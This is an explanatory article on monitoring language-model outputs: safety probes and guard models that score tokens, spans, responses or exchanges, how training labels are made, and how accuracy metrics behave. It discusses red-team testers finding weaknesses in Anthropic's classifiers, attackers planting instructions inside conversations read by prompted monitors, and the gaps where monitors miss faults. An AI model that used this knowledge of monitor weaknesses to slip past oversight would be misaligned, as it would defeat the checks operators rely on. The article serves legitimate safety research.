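# Monitoring language model outputs by token, span or whole response: signals, accuracy and cost

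## What a monitor reads, scores and decides

A safety monitor is a separate check that scores what a language model reads or writes during use and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The organisation that runs the monitor (the operator) decides what happens after an alarm, from running a second check that uses more compute to stopping the answer. Operators want monitors because training a model to refuse harmful requests has not proved robust enough, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) argue in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, which describes how Google monitors its Gemini models for requests to help with cyberattacks. Monitors can also look for milder faults, such as invented facts.

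A monitor has drawbacks even when nobody is misusing the model. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic tested an early system of its own on 5,000 ordinary conversations and found that it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

### Tokens and activations

A language model writes a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it uses the prompt and everything it has written so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, then picks one and appends it. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the prompt *x* and the tokens of the response *y*₁ to *y*_T, where T is the step at which the model stops. The part written so far is the prefix. A monitor can judge a prefix at any step, but without knowing how the response will end.

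A language model runs through a stack of layers to produce each token, and each layer computes a vector of numbers for that token. These vectors are the model's activations. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) studies three open models with 32 layers each, so a 400-token response produces 12,800 vectors. The model computes them anyway, so a monitor that reads them adds little work. Such a monitor is usually a probe, a small classifier trained on activations. The main alternative is a guard model, a separate language model that reads the text.

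The rest of this section uses one example. Someone asks a model which exercises help after a sprained ankle. The model writes 400 tokens in 20 sentences. The advice is sound and cites three studies, but the model made up the second one, including its authors, title, journal and year. The invented citation runs from token 241 to token 270.

Fabricated references are fairly common in model answers. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* reports that five graders put 350 queries about orthopaedic guidelines to the model, which fabricated 195 of 2,736 references, about 7%, though most answers contained no fabrications. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* found that more than a quarter of references in neurocritical care were fabricated, many with plausible authors, familiar journal names and coherent page numbers. A working link is weak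 evidence that a reference is real. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* reports that when the older GPT-4o attached digital identifiers to made-up sources, 21 of the 33 identifiers led to real but unrelated articles.

### Prompt, response or exchange

A prompt monitor reads the whole prompt before the model writes anything. The probes of Kramár and colleagues work this way. They combine the activations for all the prompt's tokens into one score, and if the score is above a threshold, the system can do something other than answer. A prompt monitor doesn't help with the ankle question, because there is nothing wrong with the question.

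A monitor that reads only the response would at least read the citation, but it can misjudge a response whose meaning depends on the prompt. For example, "Yes, you can safely double it" may be good advice or a fatal mistake. An exchange monitor reads the prompt and the response together.

Anthropic first used one classifier for prompts and another for responses alone. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, which reads the response together with its prompt, and asked testers to break both systems. The testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries against the pair and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, a little under half the rate, though two finds are too few to estimate the ratio reliably. The exchange classifier also used a larger model than the old response classifier, which made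 the system about 50% more expensive, so part of the gain may come from the model's size rather than from seeing the prompt.

The model computes a response token's activations from both the prompt and the preceding response tokens. A probe that reads only response activations therefore still has some access to the whole exchange, whether or not its builders intended it.

Prompts and responses also differ in how much of the text exists when the monitor judges it. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard model, Qwen3Guard, whose streaming version has a separate output for each. One output judges the prompt once, at its last token, and the other judges the response so far at every new token.

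### Four meanings of "token-level"

When researchers call a monitor "token-level", they may mean that annotators labelled individual tokens for training, that the monitor scores each token, that it gives a verdict after each token, or that the operator acts on individual tokens. A monitor can be token-level in one of these senses but not in others.

A monitor's labels, scores and decisions can cover different amounts of text, as they do in the probe of Cunningham and colleagues. Its training labels are exchange-level, with 1 for an exchange that contains any harmful content and 0 for one that contains none. But it produces token-level scores, one at every token as the model writes. In the streaming use that the training is meant for, a single flag blocks everything after it. In the full production system, a flag from the probe first triggers a larger classifier.

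Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built probes to detect the kind of fault in the ankle answer. They trained the probes on labeled spans, which are runs of tokens that form a name, a date or a citation, and the probes score every token. In a trial on short factual questions, they stopped the model as soon as any token's score passed the threshold and had the system abstain from answering. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained a monitor on labels for both responses and tokens. It ends the response once it has counted *k* harmful tokens, and the operator chooses *k*.

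| Monitor | Labelled for training | Scored | Verdict | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kramár and colleagues | prompt | prompt | once, before the response | the response as a whole |
| Cunningham and colleagues, probe | exchange | each token | at each token | the rest of the response |
| Obeso and colleagues | span | each token | at each token | the whole answer |
| Li and colleagues | response and token | each token | at each token, alarm at the *k*-th harmful one | the rest of the response |
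| *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, streaming version | response, converted to tokens | each token | at each token, alarm after two unsafe ones in a row | the response |
| Yu and colleagues | prefix ending with a sentence | the same prefix | at each sentence end | the sentence not yet shown |

Mixing up the columns can put wrong labels in the training data. Suppose an annotator labels the ankle answer "contains an invention" and a builder copies that label to all 400 tokens. The 370 tokens that are fine are now labelled as bad. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) make the same objection for harmful text in *Predict, Don't React*, where copying the label would mark an opening word like "The" as unsafe whenever the response later becomes harmful.

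A token's score can measure whether the text so far is faulty or forecast whether the continuation will be. At token 240, just before the citation, the prefix ends with "as shown by" and contains nothing false yet. A monitor trained to detect existing faults should give it a low score, while one trained to forecast should perhaps give it a high one. Kavumba and colleagues define the forecast as the expected harmfulness of the likely continuations. They estimate it by having other models continue the prefix, 16 times in their main set-up, and averaging a judge's scores. If 12 of 16 continuations invented a source and the judge gave those 1 and the rest 0, the correct forecast score at token 240 would be 0.75.

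For the moments of verdict there is a compact notation. Yu and colleagues write a monitor's schedule as Γ(*y*), the list of steps at which it decides:

- token-level: Γ(*y*) = (1, 2, …, T)
- response-level: Γ(*y*) = (T)
- sentence-level: Γ(*y*) = (τ₁, τ₂, …, τ_N), where each τ is the next step at which a sentence, or the response, ends.

At every step on its list, the monitor estimates the probability that the prefix is unsafe, given the prompt, and compares it with a threshold η. The verdict is 1 (block or revise) if the probability is at least η and 0 (release) otherwise. On the ankle answer, the token schedule gives 400 verdicts, the sentence schedule 20 and the response schedule one. The exchange classifier of Cunningham and colleagues takes tokens in batches. With batches of 50, for example, it would give eight verdicts, at (50, 100, …, 400). Li and colleagues call a verdict on the complete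 response "full detection" and any earlier verdict "partial detection".

A monitor's schedule limits how its alarms can be used. De Negri and colleagues call the first token of a failure its onset, here token 241, and distinguish three tasks by when the monitor gives its result relative to that token. A verdict at token 400 classifies a finished response, a first alarm at token 255 detects a failure under way, and one at token 236 is an early warning. Only the early warning leaves time to step in before any of the invented citation is generated. If the sentence with the citation ends at token 272, a sentence monitor first reads the citation there. The reader will have seen it by then only if the operator shows text before the verdict.

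Here is what three monitors might put out for the ankle answer, with made-up scores and a threshold of 0.8 for each:

- The token monitor produces 400 numbers. They stay near 0.05 through the advice, reach 0.3 at the first invented surname, pass the threshold at token 262 with the year, and peak at 0.91 in the page numbers.
- The span monitor produces one number for each citation: 0.10, 0.91 and 0.15. The alarm points to tokens 241 to 270.
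- The response monitor produces a single number at token 400, say 0.83. It raises an alarm, and somebody still has to check three citations to find the bad one.

The span's score of 0.91 is the highest score of any token inside it. Obeso and colleagues use this rule in their tests because the evidence of an error is often confined to a few tokens. In "born in 2002", for example, perhaps only the last digits are wrong. The annotations in those tests mark where each span starts and ends. In live use, however, their probe outputs only token scores, so an operator who wants spans needs another rule to set those boundaries.

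### Hits, false alarms and AUROC

Suppose an operator tests the response monitor on 1,000 medical answers, 100 of which contain an invented citation. The monitor in this example has only three possible scores, which keeps the arithmetic short.

| Score | Answers with an invented citation | Answers without |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 70 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 180 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 675 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

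With the threshold at 0.8, only the answers in the top row raise an alarm. The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of faulty answers that raise an alarm (70 of 100, or 70%). The false-positive rate is the share of sound answers that raise one (45 of 900, or 5%). Precision is the share of alarms raised by faulty answers (70 of 115, or 61%). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.61 × 0.70 / (0.61 + 0.70) = 0.65.

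With the threshold lowered to 0.4, the monitor also flags the middle row. It then catches 90% of the inventions at a false-positive rate of 25%, but precision drops to 29% and F1 to 0.43.

Precision and F1 also depend on how common the fault is. Suppose one answer in 100 contains an invention instead of one in ten, and the monitor still catches 70% of inventions and wrongly flags 5% of the other answers. Among 10,000 answers, it then raises 70 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so precision is 12% and F1 is about 0.21. A benchmark with many harmful examples therefore gives a higher F1 than the monitor will achieve in use if such examples are rare there.

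AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random faulty case scores higher than a random sound one, with ties counting half. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it as

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻),

where S⁺ is the score of a faulty case and S⁻ that of a sound one. In the table, a faulty answer with a score of 0.9 outscores 95% of the sound answers and ties with 5%, which is worth 0.975. One with 0.5 is worth 0.85, and one with 0.1 is worth 0.375. Weighted by their shares, this comes to 0.70 × 0.975 + 0.20 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.375 = 0.89. A monitor that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

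The AUROC is 0.89 at both thresholds, but a 5% false-alarm rate and a 25% one are very different to an operator. Gao therefore objects that people deploy a score, a rule for combining scores, and a threshold, not an AUROC. Obeso and colleagues' best probe for Llama-3.3-70B reached an AUROC of 0.91 on medical prompts held out of training, but at a false-positive rate of 10% it still missed 29% of the fabricated names, dates and citations.

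AUROC also doesn't measure how early a monitor fires. De Negri and colleagues studied responses that fall into endless repetition, and tested a rule that fires only on the last token of a response that has hit the length limit. The rule's AUROC was almost perfect, even though it fired too late to cut any response short.

Each of these rates depends on the unit being counted. The ankle answer can be counted as 30 bad tokens and 370 good ones, as one bad citation and two good ones, or as one bad response. A monitor that flags five of the 30 bad tokens has a true-positive rate of 17% by tokens and 100% by citations. The operator's costs also have a unit, the alarm unit, which is whatever the operator pays for once per false alarm. Gao points out that for models working as agents this is usually a whole task, while test results usually count rows in a dataset. If staff open one case per conversation,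 they need to know the false-positive rate per conversation.

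## Choosing the unit to judge and labelling examples of it

Before labelling begins, the builder of a monitor has to decide how much text each label covers. This depends mostly on the kind of harm. A practical test is to find the smallest part of the exchange that would let a competent reader recognise the fault.

| Harm | What a reader must see | Unit to label |
|---|---|---|
| False date, invented citation, leaked phone number | a few tokens and the text before them | span |
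| Real people or events wrongly connected | a clause or a sentence | claim |
| Mistake in a calculation | the faulty step and the steps it relies on | span or step |
| Dangerous instructions | most of the response | response |
| Coded language, or advice that is safe for one person and not for another | the prompt and the response | exchange |
| Attempt to override the model's instructions | the prompt | prompt |

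A false date takes up only a few tokens, and labelling them shows where the error is. In dangerous instructions, a quantity, a temperature and a waiting time can each be harmless alone, and the response is dangerous because it combines them, so labelling any one token would be arbitrary. When a response uses coded language, the prompt may establish what the words mean, and without it the response can read as small talk.

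The units also differ in how much work they take to label. For the ankle answer, labelling the whole response takes one judgement. Labelling spans requires marking exactly where each citation starts and ends, and searching for each one. Forecasting where the response is heading requires sampling a batch of continuations at each labelled position.

### Entities instead of claims

Older fact-checking pipelines such as SAFE and FActScore break a response into small claims, search for evidence on each and give a verdict. The claim seems the natural unit for factual errors because claims are what is true or false. Obeso and colleagues object that one sentence can yield tens of claims, each needing several searches, which is too slow for a monitor that runs while the model writes. The pipelines also rewrite the text. From the ankle answer they might extract "a trial showed that balance training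 prevents sprains", a sentence that appears nowhere in the response, so nobody can map its label back to tokens 241 to 270.

Obeso and colleagues instead label entities such as names, organisations, places, dates, quantities and citations. An entity has a clear first and last token, a monitor can score it as soon as it appears, and a false claim typically contains a false entity.

A response can also connect two real things wrongly. The annotator's instructions catch some of these errors by counting an entity as correct only if it also fits its context. The annotator sometimes went beyond the definition too, and marked whole phrases such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946" when no single name was wrong. Such phrases are a minority. In a sample of responses from Llama-3.1-8B, the median span was 5 tokens long and nine in ten had 13 tokens or fewer.

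Obeso and colleagues used prompts meant to produce errors. They took LongFact, a set of 2,280 factual prompts, and added about ten times as many of their own on specialised topics, famous people, landmark court cases and research literature. They also told the models to give as many names, numbers and dates as possible. This gives a probe plenty of false entities to learn from, though the share of entities that are false is probably higher than in ordinary use.

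Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, then marked the entities in each response and labelled them as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. Entities with either of the last two labels count as invented. An annotating model can also make things up, for example by correcting a sum of money that the response never mentioned, so Obeso and colleagues discarded every span that they could not match to the text of the response.

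### How noisy the entity labels are

A person checked 50 random spans by web search and agreed with the model's label on 84% of them. With so few spans, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 71% to 92%.

In a larger check, Obeso and colleagues had a model rephrase Wikipedia passages and insert 904 false details into 100 samples, then ran their annotation on the result. It found 729 of the errors (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the entities in the unchanged text. They add that Wikipedia facts are probably easier to check than what models invent, so the labels on real responses may be less accurate.

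Whenever the annotator marked a span containing a planted error, it correctly labelled the span false, so all its misses were errors it never marked. Training treats the tokens of these unmarked errors as harmless background. Obeso and colleagues limit the damage by giving entity tokens ten times the weight of background tokens, so a probe is penalised only slightly for giving an unmarked error a high score. The tests count only marked entities, so the reported detection rates cover only the errors that the annotator marked.

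A false-flag rate of 15.8% can make a much larger share of the "invented" labels wrong. Suppose the responses contain 1,000 entities, 200 of them false. At the measured rates, the annotator labels 161 of the false entities "invented", but also 126 of the 800 sound ones, so 44% of its "invented" labels are wrong. Across all the spans it marked, invented or not, it would still be right about 87% of the time, close to what the human check found. Agreement can therefore be high even when many positive labels are wrong, so builders should check the positives separately.

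Changing the annotator made little difference. When the stronger Claude Opus 4 relabelled 224 test responses, the probes' AUROC rose by about 0.01. However, both annotators are models from the same company, so they may make the same mistakes.

### Detection in long and short answers

Obeso and colleagues compared their probes with semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's answers vary in meaning. To score an entity, they cut the response off just before it, had the model write ten continuations and grouped those that meant the same. If *p(c)* is the share of continuations in group *c*, the score is

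H = −Σ *p(c)* log *p(c)*.

The score is 0 when all ten continuations give the same year. A split of five, three and two among three years gives a score of 1.03, which suggests that the model is guessing.

On LongFact responses from Llama-3.3-70B, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.71, a linear probe reached 0.87, and a probe trained together with small additions to the model's weights reached 0.90. At a false-positive rate of 10%, semantic entropy detected 39% of the invented entities and the two probes detected 65% and 72%. The probes also needed far less compute, since semantic entropy requires ten extra continuations for every entity. One likely reason semantic entropy did worse is that a sentence in a long answer can continue correctly in many ways, so varied continuations needn't mean that the model is guessing.

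For short answers to trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset, Obeso and colleagues also tried the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which needs no training or extra samples. For Llama-3.1-8B it reached an AUROC of 0.94, slightly above the linear probe's 0.92. Asking the model whether it had made something up also worked moderately well on short answers, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.89, but reached only 0.58 to 0.68 on sentences from long answers. A builder who tested only on trivia might conclude that span labels aren't worth paying for.

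Short answers are easy to label because each contains one fact and the correct answer is known. But probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 AUROC lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones, however many examples they were given. Probes trained on long answers lost under 0.05 when tested on short ones. The trivia data may also be too clear-cut, because Obeso and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and removed doubtful cases by keeping only questions that the model got right every time or wrong every time.

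Probes trained on the entity labels can also detect some other errors. On maths problems, the probes for Llama-3.3-70B distinguished wrong answers from right ones with AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.88. Each whole answer was given the highest score of any token in it.

*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (Liang and Wang, 2025) trains a nonlinear probe on the same kind of labels and reports an AUROC of 0.95 on LongFact, compared with 0.90 for a linear probe. Those figures deserve little weight because the paper prints identical numbers for AUROC and accuracy, which are different quantities. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the nonlinear probe caught 70% of hallucinations, barely more than the linear probe's 69%.

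### Errors in reasoning, token by token

Entity labels help little with proofs or programs, where errors are wrong steps that a web search can't check. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) labelled such errors token by token. Four models read each solution and quoted the passages they judged wrong.

On average, only 64% of the passages the models quoted matched the solution exactly, and for one of the four models only 27% did. Another model then repaired the quotations in up to three rounds, after which 98% matched. Each token's label is a weighted average of the four models' verdicts. Min and colleagues chose the weights to fit reference labels from two stronger models, GPT-5 and o3.

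The weights mattered more than the number of models. Against the reference labels, a plain average of all four models had a token-level F1 of 60 out of 100, and the weighted average had 78. A weighted average of only two of them, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, reached 79.

The reference labels are uncertain. Human raters, with help from another model, gave them 4.63 out of 5 for maths and science and 4.55 for code, but that rating doesn't measure how many tokens are mislabelled. GPT-5's own labels scored only 84 to 88 against the merged labels of GPT-5 and o3, so two strong models apparently often mark different tokens in the same faulty solution.

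Min and colleagues trained detectors that read the finished text. The largest, with 8 billion parameters, reached a token-level F1 of 64 to 69 on four maths benchmarks. It wrongly flagged 1% to 4% of tokens in correct solutions, or an average of 5 to 17 tokens in a 400-token solution. An operator who raised an alarm at any flagged token could therefore get false alarms on many correct solutions.

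Training on the maths labels carried over poorly to other material. F1 was 49 and 41 on two code benchmarks, and rose to 74 and 70 when code was added to the training data. The original training solutions all came from GPT-4o-mini. F1 fell from 65 to 41 on maths solutions by Gemini 2.0 Flash, and adding Gemini's solutions to the training data raised it only to 42.

Min and colleagues also tested a much larger model that scores whole steps of a solution. They copied each step's score to all its tokens, and the model did 30 to 57 points worse than their detector. A test that counts tokens inevitably puts a monitor that judges steps at a disadvantage, so the gap doesn't show that steps are a bad unit for someone who only needs to know which step failed.

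### Finding the first wrong token

An operator who wants to step in early cares most about where a fault begins. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (Gupta and Buscaldi, 2026) labels every token "begin", "inside" or "outside". In the ankle answer, token 241 would be "begin", tokens 242 to 270 "inside" and all the others "outside".

This makes positives rare. In the test text from SmolLM2, a small open model, 2.4% of tokens began an invention, compared with 0.48% (57 of 11,914) in the text from Mistral-7B. With so few positives, AUROC can be high even when most alarms are false. Gupta and Buscaldi therefore rely on the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. On this measure, a monitor that guesses at random scores the same as the share of positives, which is 0.024 for SmolLM2.

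One of their classifiers, which used SmolLM2's own activations, had an AUROC of 0.90 for these first tokens and an area of 0.36, which is 15 times the level expected from guessing. It found 23% of the first tokens, and 54% of its alarms were correct.

The scores for "inside" tokens can mislead in the opposite way, by making a monitor look better than it is. On text from TinyLlama, another small model, an F1 of 0.80 is only 0.07 above the 0.73 that a monitor would score by flagging every token, because 57% of the tokens in that text were "inside" tokens.

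Gupta and Buscaldi also had one model read another's text and trained the classifier on the reader's activations. When Gemma 2 read SmolLM2's text, the area under the curve rose from 0.36 to 0.47. Because Gemma 2 is the more capable model, they also tried a reader smaller than the writer. SmolLM2 reading Mistral's text reached 0.242, compared with at most 0.221 from Mistral's own activations.

That last comparison is weak evidence, as they acknowledge, because it rests on one training run and the 57 first tokens. Mistral's own activations did better with two of the five classifier designs. Incidental choices can also change the results by more than the difference being compared. On SmolLM2, the simplest classifier had an area of 0.38 with a random set of layers and 0.33 with the layers that Gupta and Buscaldi had carefully selected. Four of the five designs read the tokens that follow the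 one they judge, so they can't run while the model is writing.

### Labels for harmful content

For harmful content, labelling whole prompts or responses is cheapest, and much of the noise in the labels comes from disagreement about what counts as harmful. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a training set of 1.19 million prompts and responses. Several Qwen models voted on the label of each unlabelled example, and their votes reached an F1 above 0.9 against a small set of human labels. The Qwen team also wrote pairs of similar prompts, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake, so that the guard model wouldn't learn to treat a word like "make" as a sign of danger.

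The team added a third label, "controversial", for cases on which reasonable policies differ. To find them, it split the data in two, trained a strict and a lenient model on one half, and marked the examples in the other half that the two models labelled differently. It then swapped the halves and repeated the process.

The third label makes it possible to measure how much policy differences affect a model's score. On Aegis, a benchmark with strict rules, the largest guard model had an F1 of 91 when controversial prompts counted as unsafe and 76 when they counted as safe. On OpenAI's more permissive moderation benchmark, the scores were 69 and 81, respectively. An operator who buys or borrows labels should compare the policy behind them with its own before checking the annotators' accuracy.

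A streaming monitor also has to learn when a response turns unsafe, and a label on the whole response can't show that. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the team turns response labels into token labels in four steps:

1. For each token of an unsafe or controversial response, several language models continue the text from that token on.
2. A guard model judges the completed responses. The token becomes a candidate if at least 85% of them are unsafe or controversial, a cut-off that matched human labels well in pilot tests.
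3. Another model sees only the text up to the candidate and judges whether it is already unsafe, without guessing what comes next.
4. The first token that passes both checks is the boundary. It and every later token get the response's label, and all earlier tokens count as safe.

In a 100-token response that turns abusive at token 61, token 55 is labelled "safe" because the text so far is polite, even though perhaps 90% of its continuations are abusive. At token 61, the checks on the text so far and on its continuations both indicate abuse. Tokens 61 to 100 are then labelled "unsafe", even if the last five are a friendly goodbye. The label therefore describes the whole prefix ending at a token, not the token alone.

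The third step is included because judging an opening by its continuations alone overstates the danger. Some models drift into harmful text from an innocent opening, and without this check the opening would be labelled harmful.

People also find tokens hard to label. The Qwen team reports low agreement between annotators on single tokens, so for its test data it asked them to mark the earliest unsafe sentence and dropped the responses they disagreed on. That left 813 responses, plus 569 that include the model's reasoning. Kavumba and colleagues note that in 91% of the 813 responses, the unsafe sentence is the first one. Always choosing the first sentence would therefore be more accurate than Qwen3Guard, whose first flag falls in the right sentence in about 86% of cases.

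### Labels from likely continuations

StreamGuard, Kavumba and colleagues' monitor, also learns from sampled continuations but doesn't use a boundary. It labels each prefix with the average harm score of its continuations, which was 0.75 at token 240 of the ankle answer. Qwen's procedure would label that prefix safe because nothing in it is false yet.

The main set-up samples four continuations from each of four models, two Llama and two Qwen. Qwen3Guard scores the results, so its scoring errors carry over into the labels. Only the last token gets the label of the response as it actually ended.

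The labels also depend on which models write the continuations, and those models may behave differently from the one being monitored. When Llama-3-8B wrote all the continuations, the resulting monitor intervened by the end of the unsafe sentence in 94% of test cases, compared with 86% when Qwen2.5-7B wrote them all.

The rule for combining the scores also affects how early the monitor raises an alarm and how often it is wrong. Labelling a prefix by its worst continuation instead of the average gave earlier alarms, but raised the false-positive rate on harmless responses that resemble unsafe ones from 4.5% to 6.8%. Labelling it by the mildest continuation gave later alarms. Using the worst continuation therefore acts like lowering the monitor's threshold.

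These labels take a lot of compute because they require sampling. Labelling all 400 positions of the ankle answer, with 16 continuations each, would take 6,400 continuations. Kavumba and colleagues found that a monitor can be trained with far fewer. For the ankle answer, labelling the first 64 tokens and then every fourth would take 2,368 continuations, and labelling the first token and then every eighth would take 800. Monitors trained on these two schedules had almost the same average F1 on responses, 82.0 and 81.9.

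Forecast labels are also easier to reuse across models than boundary labels. A boundary label identifies a token by its position, which can change between models because they split text into tokens differently. Kavumba and colleagues attach their labels to stretches of text, so they could use labels made for Llama to train monitors based on Gemma and Qwen models. The one-billion-parameter Gemma monitor had an F1 of 81.3 on responses, slightly higher than the 80.2 of the Llama monitor of the same size.

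Builders can also label unfinished text directly. The StreamSafe dataset contains 62,000 labelled conversations, some complete and some partial, so a monitor can be trained on unfinished text before it is used to judge any.

### How many labelled examples a probe needs

Probes can learn from fairly small sets. Obeso and colleagues used only 2,000 labelled responses for each of three additional models, compared with a pool of about 25,000 examples for the two main models. On LongFact, linear probes reached AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.85 for the additional models and 0.85 to 0.87 for the main ones. Probes trained with additions to the model's weights reached 0.87 to 0.89 and 0.89 to 0.90, respectively. But a long response contains many entities, so 2,000 responses supply far more than 2,000 labelled spans.

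Gupta and Buscaldi used fewer positive examples. Their test set was a fifth of the data and held 57 first tokens for Mistral, so the training set probably held around 230. The best classifier trained on Mistral's own activations reached an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.22, which is over 40 times the guessing level of 0.005 but too low for a monitor that stops responses on its own. The largest classifier did worst, at 0.04, so a small classifier looks like the safer choice with a few hundred positives.

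A builder may not need new labels for every model. When Obeso and colleagues used probes trained on one model to check text from another, AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the first model's own text. A probe for Mistral-Small-24B did about as well with labels on Llama-3.1-8B's responses as with labels on Mistral's own. These tests all used the same kind of factual prompt, however, and the sharp drop that Min and colleagues saw with Gemini 2.0 Flash is a reason to label at least a small test set from the model being monitored.

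### Judging the exchange as a whole

Labelling an exchange takes one judgement, as labelling a response does, and only an exchange label covers harms that cannot be seen in the prompt or the response alone. Monitoring exchanges takes more computation, because the monitor has to process the prompt and the response together.

The main evidence that this pays off is the comparison by Cunningham and colleagues, in which testers found serious weaknesses less often in the exchange classifier than in the older pair of classifiers. A short calculation shows how much chance could explain. If the exchange classifier were no better than the pair, testers would expect 13 × 226,000 / 695,000 ≈ 4.2 finds in their 226,000 queries against it, and they made 2. When rare events occur independently at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of two or fewer is

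e^(−4.23) × (1 + 4.23 + 4.23²/2) ≈ 0.21.

An equally good classifier would thus produce a result at least this favourable about one time in five. The older rate is estimated from only 13 finds, and accounting for that uncertainty raises the probability to about 0.25. This is the chance that two or fewer of the 15 finds would fall among the exchange classifier's share of the queries if the two classifiers were equally good.

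At the older rate, this many queries would have had an 8% chance of producing at most one find and a 1.5% chance of producing none, so only a result of no finds would have met the usual 5% standard. These figures also assume that finds are independent, which is generous because testers learn from their earlier attempts and one success can lead to another.

The 50% higher running cost is much better established than the gain, though Anthropic later reduced the cost by using a cheap probe to select which exchanges the classifier reads. Operators worried about coded language or advice that depends on who is asking have a stronger reason to judge whole exchanges, because separate monitors each read only part of the evidence.

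## How text monitors and activation probes work

A builder who has labelled examples still has to choose whether the monitor will compute its score from the conversation's text or the model's activations. Anyone who can see the conversation can use its text, but usually only the organisation that runs the model can read its activations.

### Counting words

The simplest text monitor gives every word a weight. It multiplies each weight by the number of times the word occurs, adds up the products and a constant, and turns the sum *z* into a probability with the sigmoid function:

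σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

The result is 0.5 when *z* is 0 and approaches 1 as *z* grows. Suppose "detonator" has a weight of 3, "recipe" has a weight of −1 and the constant is −2. A prompt that contains "detonator" and no other weighted word scores σ(1) = 0.73. Adding "recipe" lowers the score to σ(0) = 0.5.

This monitor runs on any computer, and its weights show exactly why it fired. But it ignores word order, so "Don't mix bleach and ammonia, open a window" and "Mix bleach and ammonia, don't open a window" get the same score.

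Word counts are also a useful check on test data. If they separate harmful examples from harmless ones almost as well as a large model does, the two groups probably just differ in topic, and the test can't show that the large model detects anything more.

### Guard models and prompted models

A guard model reads text in order, as any language model does. The generative version in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* receives a long instruction that contains the task, the safety policy, nine categories of harm, the conversation and the required output format. It then writes a safety level and a category and, when it is checking an assistant's response, whether the assistant refused.

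A guard model computes a probability for each word it could write. An operator can use the probability of a verdict word such as "harmful" as a score and adjust the threshold, which a written verdict alone doesn't allow. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, trained classifiers that read a prompt followed by a fixed question and complete it with "harmful" or "not". If a classifier gives "harmful" a probability of 0.3, the score is 0.3.

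A general model can do the same job without special training. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also asked the model they were protecting whether content was harmful and measured the probability it gave to "harmful". Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, instead gave GPT-4 a written description of what to look for in each category of misuse.

The operator of a prompted model can change the policy by editing its description. However, the model receives the operator's instructions and the suspicious conversation in one input, so an attacker can plant instructions in the conversation. Rozenfeld and colleagues included such attacks in their tests.

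Qwen3Guard's instruction contains a policy too, but the Qwen team trained the model on one set of rules. An operator who rewrites the policy should test whether the verdicts change with it.

### A text monitor that scores every token

Qwen3Guard's streaming version uses small classifiers, called classification heads, instead of generating a verdict as text. The heads take as input the last layer's vector, which a language model normally converts into probabilities for the next token. At each token of the response, one head gives the probabilities of "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe", and another gives the probabilities of the categories.

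The heads avoid a lot of rereading. To compare the two versions, the Qwen team had the generative one judge unfinished responses by resubmitting all the text so far after every 32 new tokens. For the 400-token ankle answer, that means 13 submissions totaling 2,896 response tokens, while the streaming version reads each token once. For an 800-token answer, the generative version reads 10,400 response tokens and the streaming version reads 800. The streaming version's F1 is about two points lower because it has to judge each token without seeing the rest of the response.

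The streaming version is token-level, yet it reads only text. Its heads do use activations, but these belong to the guard model, which computes them from the text that the assistant has written. An operator can therefore run it beside a model whose internals are out of reach. The unit a monitor scores and the signal it uses are separate choices, and all four combinations exist:

| | One score or verdict for the whole text | A score at every token |
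|---|---|---|
| Reads text | Qwen3Guard, generative | Qwen3Guard, streaming |
| Reads the monitored model's activations | Kramár and colleagues | Obeso and colleagues |

### The model's own token probabilities

A monitor can score a token by the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which measures the model's uncertainty about what to write. Suppose that at the year in the invented citation, the model assigns probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to four different years. The entropy is then 1.28. For a year that appeared many times in the training data, the probabilities might be 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, which gives an entropy of 0.17.

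Some providers return the probabilities of the likeliest tokens along with the text, so an operator doesn't always need access to the model itself.

As with semantic entropy, a high value may only mean that a sentence can continue correctly in many ways. A model that knows a dangerous procedure well can write it out with low entropy at every step, so a low value doesn't prove that the text is safe. This signal is therefore better suited to detecting invented facts than harmful content. Obeso and colleagues got their good results with it on short trivia answers, where there is little choice of wording.

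### Linear probes

A linear probe has the same formula as the word-count monitor, with activations in place of counts:

*p*_t = σ(**w** · **h**_t + *b*).

Here **h**_t is the vector that one layer computes for token *t*, **w** is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts only **w** and *b* and leaves the model unchanged.

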